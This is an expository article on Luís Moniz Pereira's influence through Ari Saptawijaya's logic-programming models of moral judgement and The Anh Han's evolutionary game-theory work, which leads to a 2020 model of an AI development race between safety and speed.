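# Luís Moniz Pereira's influence through his students on machine ethics and AI race modelling

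## Pereira's group in Lisbon and the two doctorates

Luís Moniz Pereira, born in Lisbon in 1947, is a Portuguese computer scientist and emeritus professor at Universidade Nova de Lisboa (NOVA). He became known for his work in logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer derives answers to queries from them. He later worked on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that can make moral judgements or follow moral rules, and evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread in a population when players tend to copy those who earn more. Two doctoral researchers from his group extended this later work. Ari Saptawijaya, from Indonesia, wrote moral reasoning as logic programs. The Anh Han, from Vietnam, began with methods for recognising what others intend, then modelled how agreements help people cooperate. In 2020, he built a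 model of AI developers racing for a prize with Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. People outside Lisbon have read both lines of work, though it is unclear how much of that is due to Pereira.

Pereira came to logic programming early. In 1977 he, David Warren and Fernando Pereira published a comparison of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, with LISP, the language most AI researchers then used. He became founding president of the Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Association in 1983, according to Academia Europaea's *Luís Moniz Pereira*. He also founded NOVA's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and directed it from 1993 to 2008, according to the author's note in Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016). The papers from his middle years that Academia Europaea lists are about reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives (1995),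 updating a knowledge base (2000) and abduction (2004), which picks from a list of allowed hypotheses or actions those that would explain an observation or achieve a goal. He and Saptawijaya later applied all three to moral problems.

When Antunes (2018) interviewed him for the magazine *Visão*, Pereira was 70 and working full time on AI. He had retired about a decade earlier, which would mean he retired before either student finished. In those years he focused on how to put moral concepts into machines, which were becoming more autonomous. Some could already fire a weapon without a human order. Earlier in 2018 he had warned in the weekly *Expresso* of the "malicious use of AI" and asked for ethics to be included in European plans to make the continent's AI more competitive, as his laboratory, NOVA LINCS, reported in *Artificial Intelligence without ethics?* (2018).

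He has continued to publish in both fields. The 2023 entries on his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Luís Moniz Pereira*, include work with Alexandre Miguel Pinto on the structure of logic programs, a three-page piece in *AI & Society* titled "A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task", and a conference paper on guilt with Theodor Cimpeanu and Han. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) later published a journal article on the same subject, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*.

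### Logic programs, abduction and counterfactuals

The trolley problem, a standard example in moral philosophy, fits in five lines of a logic program. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, or push a heavy man into its path to stop it.

```
five_saved  <- divert.
one_killed  <- divert.
five_saved  <- man_hit.
man_hit     <- push.
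false       <- man_hit.
```

The arrow stands for "if", so the first line means that the five survive if the bystander diverts the trolley. The computer treats anything it cannot derive as false. No line makes `divert` or `push` true, because these are the actions that the computer may assume (the "abducibles"). Given the goal `five_saved`, it works backwards. The first line leads directly to `divert`, while the third leads to `man_hit` and the fourth from there to `push`. Abduction therefore returns two ways to save the five. The last line is an integrity constraint, a rule that forbids certain combinations of conclusions. Here it forbids any solution that makes `man_hit` true, which removes `push` and leaves `divert`.

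Philosophers of science usually understand abduction as inferring the best explanation of some evidence. In their 2015 book chapter *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use the word more widely. The thing to "explain" can also be a state of the world that an agent wants to bring about, and the explanation is then a set of actions.

The program above has an obvious weakness, because whoever wrote the last line had already decided that pushing is wrong. Counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if some past event had not occurred, let the computer make part of that judgment. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good end but not as a means to it. One can test whether a harm was a means by asking whether the good end would have come about without it. Pereira and Saptawijaya answer that question in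 three steps, which they adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of causation, leaving out his probabilities.

1. Abduction explains what happened. Suppose the trolley hit the heavy man and the five survived. Only `push` accounts for both, and the computer holds that background fixed.
2. An update changes the program so that the "if" part of the counterfactual holds. The computer overrides the fourth line and sets `man_hit` to false, although `push` stays true.
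3. The computer works out again what follows. The first line cannot save the five, because nobody diverted the trolley, and the third cannot save them either, because the trolley missed the man.

Without the harm the five die, so the harm was a means and the push is impermissible. Diverting the trolley gives the opposite result. If the bystander diverts it and the computer then sets `one_killed` to false, the first line still saves the five and the fifth line is no longer necessary, so that death was a side effect. A person still has to write the causal rules and mark which events count as harms, and both require a good deal of moral judgement.

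### A population that copies success

Nobody in the trolley program has to worry about what anyone else will do. In the prisoner's dilemma that is the whole difficulty. Two players choose at the same moment either to cooperate, which means paying a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, or to defect, which means doing nothing. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a player earns the following:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
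|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get nothing where two cooperators would have had two points each.

Evolutionary game theorists drop the assumption that players reason this out. Picture a population of *N* players, each with a fixed strategy and each earning the average of its games against all the others. From time to time a player A compares its earnings with those of a random player B, and copies B's strategy with probability

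1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A)))

where π_A and π_B are the two players' earnings and β measures how much earnings sway the decision. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss. At high β, players nearly always copy someone richer and almost never someone poorer. Very occasionally a player also switches strategy at random.

If random switches are rare enough, the population is uniform nearly all the time, because a newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next newcomer turns up. The population then moves back and forth between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. A strategy's long-run share is the fraction of time that the population spends using it (in mathematical terms, its weight in the stationary distribution). For the prisoner's dilemma the long-run share of cooperation comes to

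1 / (1 + e^(β(b + c(N − 1))))

With 100 players and β = 0.01, that is about 26.5 per cent. It falls to roughly one part in 27,000 when β is 0.1. In this bare version of the game, cooperation survives only by chance, when players give little weight to earnings.

Later models also rely heavily on the concept of risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more on average when the opponent is equally likely to use either of two strategies. Against such an opponent a cooperator averages 0.5 and a defector 1.5, so defection is risk-dominant. The concept is more interesting in games where each strategy does best against itself. If a defector who exploits a cooperator has to pay a fine of 1.5, exploitation earns 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so nobody in a cooperating population gains by defecting. But cooperation now averages 0.5 and defection 0.75, so defection is still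 risk-dominant, and a large population of imitators will still spend most of its time defecting. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant only when the fine exceeds 2. A penalty can therefore be large enough to keep cooperation stable once everyone cooperates, but too small to get the population to that point very often.

### Morality in two realms

Pereira and Saptawijaya divide machine ethics into an individual realm and a collective realm. In the individual realm, they use logic programming to model what a single agent knows, how it chooses and how it justifies its choice. The collective realm concerns how norms emerge in a population, usually of simple-minded agents that each act from a fixed repertoire. They argue that the two realms belong together because thinking individuals make up populations and evolved jointly with them.

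They join the realms by giving the simple agents some cognition. An agent might recognise what another intends, apologise for a mistake, or ask for a commitment, which is an agreement made before play. Setting up a commitment lowers an agent's payoff, and breaking it brings a penalty. Pereira and his co-authors found that each of these abilities raised cooperation in their simulations, and that combining them raised it further. The 2025 guilt study continues this approach. Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* explains that the researchers programmed guilt into simple software agents as a drive to punish themselves after harming another, and found that it could be a stable strategy that increased cooperation.

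This link is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. The agents that recognise intentions do so with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, and then play one of a fixed set of strategies. They do not reason about double effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya acknowledge part of this. They had not yet let one strategy evolve by taking over features of another, and they leave open which results about reasoning in small groups carry over to evolving populations, beyond a class of cases identified in earlier work on learning. When they ask whether results carry over for human morality, they answer with "a resounding 'Yes'", because morality concerns groups as well as populations, requires cognition and must have evolved. This is a good reason to think that the realms are connected, but a much weaker reason to expect a finding in one to hold in the other.

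They also adopt functionalism, the philosophical position that a mental operation, like a computer program, is defined by its organisation rather than by what it runs on. A reader who thinks moral judgement needs a body or real feeling will accept the simulations only as studies of cooperation.

The two doctorates follow this division fairly closely. *Machine ethics via logic programming* (Saptawijaya, 2015) belongs to the individual realm. Han's thesis belongs mainly to the collective one, although its first half is about how a single agent can recognise intentions, with a logic program supplying the context. The two students also collaborated, writing a paper with Pereira in 2012 on moral reasoning under uncertainty.

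### Who supervised and examined whom

The title page of Han's doctoral thesis, *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation* (May 2012), lists Pereira as supervisor. Tom Lenaerts and Fariba Sadri were the examiners, and Francisco Santos sat on the jury. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, who published the AI race model together eight years later, thus all took part in this examination.

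In the thesis acknowledgements, Han thanks Pereira for years of discussion, going back to his master's degree, and for comments on each chapter. But he credits Santos with "significant guidance for the evolutionary part" of the research, and with scientific connections that he calls crucial for his career. Santos and the physicist Jorge Pacheco helped arrange a visit to Arne Traulsen's group at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, and Pacheco lent the computer cluster for several of the simulations. Han also thanks Saptawijaya as one of the friends who helped, and as one of four people besides Pereira who read the final draft. So at least two senior people supported the half of the thesis that led towards the AI race model.

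Saptawijaya's doctorate, from the same university, followed in 2015. The supervisor field in the university repository's record is blank, but other evidence strongly suggests that Pereira supervised it. The two had published together on the trolley problem since 2007. *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* (Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2015) lists the same Lisbon laboratory as the address for both, and their joint book came out in February 2016. They also kept working together at a distance, as their later paper *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* gives Saptawijaya's address as Universitas Indonesia.

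### Four kinds of evidence for influence

Supervision, co-authorship, citation and reuse of a method by others are different kinds of evidence of influence. Supervision shows that a teacher had the opportunity to shape a student's questions and tools. Han's acknowledgements suggest that other people may have had that opportunity too.

Co-authorship is better evidence that someone contributed to a particular piece of work, though it rarely shows what they contributed. Pereira's place in the author lists varies, and it doesn't show which ideas were his. His name comes first on the 2016 book and second on the 2015 paper with Saptawijaya. On the AI papers with Han that Academia Europaea lists, he is second of three authors in 2019 and last of four in 2022.

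*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, cites the same 2016 work by Pereira and co-authors under both logic-based machine ethics and evolutionary game theory, and describes Pereira and colleagues as having championed the game-theoretic approach. This is recognition from outside the group in both areas. Pereira's total citation count cannot measure the reception of the AI race model, because most of the citations accumulated before the model existed. Of the 8,718 citations that Google Scholar credited to him in January 2023, only 1,115 dated from 2018 or later.

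Reuse takes the most work, because a research group with no tie to Lisbon has to apply the counterfactual test or the race model to a problem of its own and get a useful result. Even then, the credit is for the method and has to be shared among everyone who built it.

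## Saptawijaya's logic programs for moral judgement, 2007 to 2026

Pereira and Saptawijaya's first programs for trolley problems, from 2007, ran on ACORDA, a logic programming system that Pereira and Gonçalo Lopes had described the year before. ACORDA works out the consequences of each available action before choosing one.

### Six trolley cases in ACORDA

*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, by Pereira and Saptawijaya, uses six cases from John Mikhail's research on moral judgement. In each case, someone can save five people through an action that leads to one man's death, and the cases differ only in how he dies. Mikhail had found that people from very different backgrounds largely agree about which of these actions are permissible.

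| Case | How the man dies | Most people's judgement | ACORDA's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The trolley hits him on a side track | Permissible | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Someone shoves him in front of the trolley | Impermissible | Watch |
| Loop Track | His body slows the trolley on a side track that loops back | Impermissible | Watch |
| Man-in-front | He stands in front of a heavy object that slows the trolley | Permissible | Throw the switch |
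| Drop Man | A switch drops him into the trolley's path | Impermissible | Watch |
| Collapse Bridge | A switch brings down the footbridge he is standing on | Permissible | Throw the switch |

The possible actions are hypotheses, as in any abductive program. In the Bystander case they are `watching` and `throwing_switch`, and a chain of rules leads from each one to an outcome. An integrity constraint rejects every scenario with an intentional killing. If more than one action is left, a preference rule picks the one with the fewest deaths. In a second paper from 2007, *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, Pereira and Saptawijaya vary the number of people on the side track. With one to four people, the program selects `throwing_switch`. With five or more, it selects `watching`, because the preference rule breaks ties in favour of doing nothing.

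The hard part is deciding what counts as an intentional killing, and the programmers largely settle this in advance. The Footbridge program treats a killing as intentional if a human body stops the trolley and unintentional if an inanimate object does. When Pereira and Saptawijaya put a rock next to the man on the bridge, this rule led the program to push the rock instead of the man. But the rule also builds in double effect's verdict on pushing the man. The Bystander program has a different rule, which labels any death from diverting the trolley unintentional. Each case is a separate program, and for one version of Footbridge they replaced the preference rule as well.

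In 2012 Han joined Saptawijaya and Pereira to model a case with uncertain facts, which *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality* summarises. A jury knows that a man fell from a bridge and died, and that the accused was on the bridge with him, but nobody saw a push. The program calculates the probability of an intentional push based on whether the accused was running and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if that probability reaches 0.95, so new evidence can reverse the verdict.

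### Counterfactuals in QUALM

Saptawijaya's 2015 thesis added counterfactuals, tabling (storing answers for reuse), and the updating of moral rules while a program runs. QUALM, an open-source program that runs on a version of Prolog called XSB, combines all three. Its name comes from the motto "No morality without qualm", according to InterProlog's *Welcoming “Programming Machine Ethics”* (2016), which announced support for QUALM in the firm's programming tool. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Logic programming systems affording morality experiments*, point out that ACORDA was not designed for a general treatment of morality.

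QUALM can apply the doctrine of double effect without labelling any killing as intentional. It uses a counterfactual test, under which an action is impermissible if the goal would have failed without the harm.

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya apply a counterfactual test to two bombings discussed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Both end a war and kill the same number of civilians. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target and kills civilians nearby. Without the civilian deaths, the war would have continued in the first case but still ended in the second. Under the test, the terror bombing is therefore impermissible and the tactical bombing permissible, as double effect requires.

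To remove the deaths, QUALM adds a condition to the rule that produced them, roughly "unless someone has switched this off", and then switches the rule off. The original rule stays in the program and may still help explain the decision later.

### The foggy-day trolley

Saptawijaya and Pereira's best example combines a counterfactual with an update. A side track loops back to the main line, so a trolley sent down it will come round and kill the five unless something stops it. A heavy man is standing on the loop. The day is foggy, and the bystander at the switch sees only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. In simplified form, the bystander's knowledge looks like this:

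```
on_side_track  <- divert.
man_hit        <- on_side_track, man_there.
five_saved     <- straight, on_side_track.
five_saved     <- loop, man_hit, man_heavy.
straight       <- fog.
loop           <- not fog.
fog.   man_there.   man_heavy.
```

Commas mean "and", and the last line lists plain facts. The third and fourth lines matter most. Diverting the trolley onto a straight side track is enough to save the five, but on a loop the trolley also has to hit something heavy enough to stop it.

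The goal is `five_saved`, and abduction finds one way to reach it, `divert`. The test then runs as follows.

1. The diversion sends the trolley down the side track, where it hits the man (lines one and two).
2. Because of the fog, the program treats the track as straight (line five), so the third line saves the five.
3. The computer now supposes that the trolley did not hit the man. The third line makes no mention of him, so the five still survive.

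His death is a side effect, and diverting the trolley is permissible.

Later the fog lifts and the bystander sees the loop. An update makes `fog` false, so the sixth line now applies and the third no longer does. The five can now survive only under the fourth line, which requires the trolley to hit the man. When the computer again tests the case in which the trolley misses the man, the fourth line fails and the five die. The man's body stops the trolley, so the same diversion is now impermissible.

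Pereira and Saptawijaya deliberately apply the test from the point of view of the person who acts, so the verdict depends on what that person believed, even though the track, the trolley and the man stay the same.

They also defend the bystander in hindsight, using one counterfactual nested inside another. Had the bystander known about the loop, the five would still have died without the diversion, so on this view the bystander had no morally better option, even in hindsight. This defence is weak by itself, since someone who pushes a man off a footbridge can say the same. The difference is that the bystander, at the time, had good reason to think the man's death would play no part in the rescue.

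### Triple effect as an exception

The doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley in the loop case, but Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a psychological study in which 56 per cent of respondents thought it permissible, and they report that most moral philosophers agree. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to accommodate this case. She distinguishes between doing something *in order that* a harm occurs and doing it *because* the harm will occur. Her doctrine permits someone to divert the trolley because it will hit the man and stop, provided they do not divert it in order to hit him.

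The program expresses this as a second counterfactual, whether the trolley would still have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. In the loop case it would have, because he was already on the track, so triple effect permits the diversion. Pereira and Saptawijaya contrast this with a version in which the loop is empty and the bystander also has to push a man onto it. The trolley would not have hit him without the push, and both doctrines condemn the action.

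Saptawijaya and Pereira connect the two doctrines through Scanlon's contractualism, on which people justify their actions by principles that others could not reasonably reject. Such principles can have exceptions. Double effect gives the general rule against diverting the trolley onto a loop, and triple effect gives a reason for an exception.

The program gives the right answer in both loop cases, but it does so by checking whether anyone pushed the victim into place. Kamm's distinction concerns a person's reasons for acting, which the program does not represent.

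### New rules and stored answers

Updates can change moral rules as well as facts. Saptawijaya and Pereira show this with a robot that has to rescue a princess from a castle guarded by a giant spider and a human ninja. The robot's program scores its prospects at 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja. One rule, which they call utilitarian, lets the robot fight only if the score is above 0.6, so when that rule is switched on, it chooses to fight the ninja.

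The princess objects to killing humans. Her demand contradicts the robot's stored answer, and the spider is still too dangerous to fight, so the rescue fails. She then switches on a "knight" rule, which requires the robot to save her whatever the risk. The robot fights the spider and does not survive.

The stored answer in this story is an example of tabling. A program that has already worked out what to do can look up the answer if the new situation is compatible with the old one. Saptawijaya and Pereira compare tabling to fast moral intuition, drawing on the dual-process model in psychology, in which some moral judgements come from slow deliberation and others from automatic reactions.

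Stored answers resemble quick reactions in speed. They are less suited to modelling conflict between intuition and deliberation, because a stored answer only repeats an earlier deliberation, while many psychologists think that a quick reaction can oppose what deliberation recommends. Saptawijaya and Pereira model that conflict by using the constraint against intentional killing to represent the intuitive reaction and the comparison of deaths to represent deliberation.

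### How much depends on the encoding

In 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya worked from data in which most people judged the loop case impermissible, and their program produced the same result. They later cited a study in which 56 per cent judged it permissible, and their program matched that result too when it used the doctrine of triple effect. Because their method can produce either result, matching one of them does little to support it.

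Saptawijaya and Pereira reply that they aim to show that logic programming can express moral viewpoints and dilemmas, not to defend the viewpoints or resolve the dilemmas. By that standard, the tools' ability to encode rival doctrines is a strength, and the examples show well what logic programming can express. But in the 2007 papers they had larger ambitions, including moral behaviour for autonomous machines. A robot would need someone to write the right causal rules before it faced a dilemma.

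A sequel to the foggy-day story illustrates why this is difficult. The man on the loop turns out to be too light to stop the trolley, so the bystander pushes a heavy cart onto the track, not knowing that a heavy man is inside. Saptawijaya and Pereira conclude that double effect forbids the push because the heavy man's death was a means to saving the five, but that triple effect permits it because the bystander pushed the cart and not the man.

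Neither half of this holds up well. In the rules they print, the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley by itself. If the trolley had missed the man, it would still have hit the cart and the five would still have survived, so the test should classify his death as a side effect. In the triple effect half, once the program includes the man in the cart, it contains the same facts whether the bystander learned of him afterwards or knew all along, so the same excuse would cover someone who knowingly pushed an occupied cart in front of a trolley.

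The counterfactual test also has trouble when either of two harms would have been enough, which philosophers of causation call overdetermination. Pereira and Saptawijaya give an example in which two allied countries both bomb civilians to end a war. If the computer removes only one country's victims, the other country's victims still terrify the enemy and the war still ends. Each country could then claim that its own victims were a side effect. They avoid this by treating the allies as a single agent and removing all the victims at once. This is sensible, but the programmer had to foresee the problem and supply the solution.

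### Reviews, citations and later work

Pereira and Saptawijaya collected this research in their 2016 book *Programming Machine Ethics*, which early reviewers received warmly. Sean Welsh, then in the philosophy department at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, wrote in *Minds and Machines* that the book "cuts deeper and broader than any other book yet on the market" (Welsh 2016). He called it a must-read for people interested in formalising moral problems so that robots can solve them, and noted that it is mostly about how to program moral rules into machines.

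The publisher's page for Pereira and Saptawijaya's book also quotes Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, who praised its "well-crafted computer implementations". Kowalski was a sympathetic reader who had already discussed the promise of logic programming for machine ethics in his own 2011 book, following the Lisbon group's early papers.

The closest thing to reuse came two years later, when Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues modelled the bystander, footbridge and loop cases again in *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (2018). They say that Pereira and Saptawijaya's work inspired them, but criticise it for lacking a general method for ethical dilemmas and for not being connected to any theory of how people reason. Their alternative builds on a theory that they and others had already applied to human reasoning tasks such as syllogisms. That theory treats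 a statement that no rule supports as unknown, whereas the Lisbon programs treat it as false.

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues kept the trolley cases and counterfactuals but replaced most of the technical method. This shows real influence, but the group had a connection to the original authors, since one of its four members worked at Saptawijaya's university in Indonesia.

Elsewhere, the evidence of influence is mostly citations. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) lists seven works by Pereira and Saptawijaya. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) has one paragraph on Pereira's group, which names ACORDA, QUALM and the probabilistic system behind the jury example. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi are more enthusiastic about inductive logic programming, in which a computer learns rules from examples. One system they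 describe, MedEthEx, gives advice on medical dilemmas and uses past cases to learn when one action is preferable to another. Such learning would spare programmers some of the hand-coding that QUALM requires, although somebody would still have to judge the examples.

*Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) also cites the 2016 book and a later one by Pereira and António Lopes. Citation counts for individual papers are modest. Universitas Indonesia's research portal lists 27 Scopus citations for *Modeling morality with prospective logic*, the book-chapter version of the first ACORDA paper.

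In Indonesia, Saptawijaya continued to work on TABDUAL, the tabling system for abduction on which QUALM draws. TABDUAL used a lot of memory, and in *Tabling Optimization for Contextual Abduction*, Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya (2020) found that it could also apply integrity constraints wrongly. In one of their examples, a constraint forbids two hypotheses from both holding of the same object. The old system checked the constraint for one object but not the other, and returned a solution that violated it. In other cases it rejected valid solutions.

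An error like this would matter in a moral program that relies on a constraint to rule out killing. Dewoprabowo and Saptawijaya fix it by listing the forbidden combinations in advance and rejecting any solution that contains one. With this and other changes, the system used less memory and could answer harder queries than before. Their real-world test problem concerned the use of drugs to prevent cancer.

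## From Han's thesis on commitments to a model of the AI race, 2012 to 2020

In his doctoral research, Han asked how cooperation can survive among players who meet only once and know nothing of each other's past. His answer, in Chapter 6 of his 2012 thesis, is that players should agree on terms first and penalise whoever breaks them. The AI race model of 2020 uses the same mathematical methods.

### Paying for a broken promise

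Han starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. He then adds another kind of cooperator, the proposer, who asks the other player to commit to cooperating before they play. The proposer gives up a small amount ε to arrange the deal. If the other player refuses, the two don't play. If the other player accepts and then defects, the defector gives the proposer δ in compensation.

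Three other strategies compete with the proposers. Plain cooperators accept any deal and cooperate, but never propose one. Open defectors refuse deals and defect. False committers accept deals and defect anyway. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 4, the player named on the left earns:

| | Against proposer | Against plain cooperator | Against open defector | Against false committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 0.975 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.95 |
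| **Plain cooperator** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Open defector** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **False committer** | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In a population of 100 whose members have a fairly strong tendency to copy more successful players (β = 1), the long-run shares are 77 per cent for proposers, 19 per cent for open defectors, and 2 per cent each for plain cooperators and false committers. Without proposers, the long-run share of cooperation would be practically zero.

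The defectors keep their 19 per cent because plain cooperators now and then take over the population from proposers. Plain cooperators do slightly better than proposers, since they never give up any payoff to arrange deals. Once nobody proposes deals, defectors spread quickly. Proposers then win the population back, because two proposers earn nearly 1 each when they meet, while a proposer who meets an open defector loses only 0.05.

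A penalty of 4 is more than the proposers need. Under Han's formulas for large populations, they have the advantage over false committers once the penalty δ exceeds about 1.04, and over open defectors as long as ε stays below 0.4.

Many earlier models relied on costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's further. This leaves the punisher worse off than a cooperator who lets others do the punishing, and defectors can also punish cooperators. In Han's model, the defector has agreed to the penalty in advance. The penalty goes to the victim, so a proposer earns about three times as much from a false committer as from an honest partner. Han, Pereira and colleagues report in *Emergence of Cooperation via Intention Recognition, Commitment, and Apology* that commitments led to more cooperation than simple costly punishment. They also tested a free-rider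 who cooperates if someone else proposes a deal and defects otherwise. Proposers did best against this strategy if they insisted on sharing the cost of the arrangement.

The model's weak point is that compensation is always paid. Han mentions contracts, reputation and guilt as possible reasons for paying, but doesn't explain how the penalty would be set up. He also notes that a profit of 2.95 could tempt people to lure others into deals and then stop them from keeping their word. Both problems would be serious in an agreement between AI developers, who may have no court to enforce payment.

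### From agreements to AI developers

After his doctorate, Han did postdoctoral research at Lenaerts's two universities in Brussels, and later moved to Teesside University in England. According to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which names Han, Pereira and Lenaerts as project coordinators, the three applied together for money from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists a grant of $224,747, with Han as primary investigator. Teesside led the project from 30 November 2018 to 31 July 2021, with NOVA and the Brussels universities as partners.

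The project's abstract promised ways to encourage safety "without undue restrictions that would slow down development". So the group worried about over-regulation from the start, and the race model later gave them an argument against it.

In January 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts set out a research agenda in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. They would first build basic models of the race, then add rewards and punishments that developers give each other, and finally those from institutions. They also planned to adapt their commitment models to safety agreements and to drop the assumption that anyone who breaks a deal pays compensation, which was the weak point in Han's thesis.

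Economists had modelled patent races since the 1970s, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. In that model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows its own or any rival's, and each team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Surprisingly, teams are safer when they know no one's capability than when they know only their own or everyone's.

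In the agenda, Han and his co-authors credit this model but note that it lacks incentives for safety and teams that adapt their strategies over time. Armstrong and colleagues set every team's payoff to zero after a disaster, which, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, assumes that a disaster affects all firms equally. Han and his co-authors call the risk in an AI race "more individualized", although on the same page they also envisage a disaster in which all teams lose. In the preliminary race model in the supplement, only the winning team loses its benefits.

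### Speed against safety in a short race

Santos joined the other three for the full AI race model. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues first described it as a model of "the race for AI supremacy". The 2020 journal version has a more cautious subtitle, "A Social Dynamics Analysis of an Idealised AI Race", and they warn in its abstract that belief in a race can be enough to start one. Pereira is listed second of the four, and Han and Lenaerts are the corresponding authors on the 2019 version.

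In the model, two developers need *W* steps to reach a large prize *B*. In each round a developer can work safely, which costs *c* and advances it by one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and advances it by *s* steps (*s* > 1). The two also share a benefit *b* each round from selling intermediate products, and the faster one gets more. With probability p_r, a developer that always works unsafely has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. One that works unsafely half the time runs half that risk. A developer working unsafely may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing from that round's product.

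Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe (starting safely and then copying the other developer's last move). As in Han's thesis, strategies that earn more tend to spread by imitation.

In a short race the prize is so large that *b*, *c* and detection hardly matter. Two safe developers take *W* rounds and split the prize, so each averages *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers split it after only *W*/*s* rounds, so without a disaster each averages *s* times as much. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize. Measured in units of *B*/*W*, a developer's average payoff per round is:

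| | Other is safe | Other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p_r)s | (1 − p_r)s/2 |

Universal safety pays the developers more than universal unsafe work if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Imitation favours safety only if safety is risk-dominant. That requires 1/2 + 0 to exceed (1 − p_r)s + (1 − p_r)s/2, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

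If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two boundaries are at risks of 0.33 and 0.78. The dilemma zone lies between them, where all the developers would be better off working safely but imitation leads to unsafe work. At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones 0.3 each, but a lone unsafe developer earns 0.6 and its safe rival nothing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.7, the lone unsafe developer earns only 0.45, so nobody in a safe population gains by switching to unsafe work. Unsafe work is still risk-dominant, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one earns nothing.

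Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone, where safety spreads without any regulation. They call the range below 0.33 the innovation zone. Unsafe work spreads there too, but it also gives developers a higher average payoff, so they argue that enforcing safety would do harm. The conditional strategy doesn't move either boundary, because a developer using it has already fallen behind by the time it responds to an unsafe rival. The group's follow-up on rewards and punishments, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), starts from the same three zones.

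### When the prize is far away

In a long race the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care mainly about what they earn each round. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no detection, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p_r), so universal safety pays better only if the risk exceeds 0.5. But the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe work from a risk of 0.25, because a long race leaves plenty of time to retaliate. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation can therefore lead developers to work safely even though they would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage risk-taking, and that less monitoring would raise welfare.

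This result depends on a questionable payoff. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival works unsafely from the second round on, so it should run almost the full risk of disaster, but the payoff table gives it no risk. The omission may be left over from the preliminary model, in which a disaster could hurt only the winner. If the conditional developer bore the risk of its own unsafe work, its boundary would move from 0.25 to 0.5, and the gap would close. Similarly, in the supplement, the boundary for the conditional strategy coincides with the one for welfare when a disaster hits both developers in full.

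The argument for risk-taking still holds in another part of the long race, where the risk is low and unsafe work is fairly likely to be detected. A developer caught working unsafely loses that round's whole market to a safe rival, so safety can spread even when a population of unsafe developers would earn more.

### The case for taking risks

In 2021 members of the group wrote *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* for a general audience in The Conversation. They argued that reluctance to regulate AI "may actually be justified" because regulation may stifle innovation. Their model supports this for low-risk races, but only because of how it counts gains and losses.

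The innovation zone exists because Han and colleagues average payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones and might lose it, so all they gain is time. Dividing by the number of rounds makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth one and a half times as much. This makes sense for a company that can go straight into another race, but much less sense for a one-off prize such as lasting supremacy in AI. If one counts total winnings instead, speed no longer appears in either formula, the innovation zone disappears, and the dilemma zone covers every risk from 0 to 0.67.

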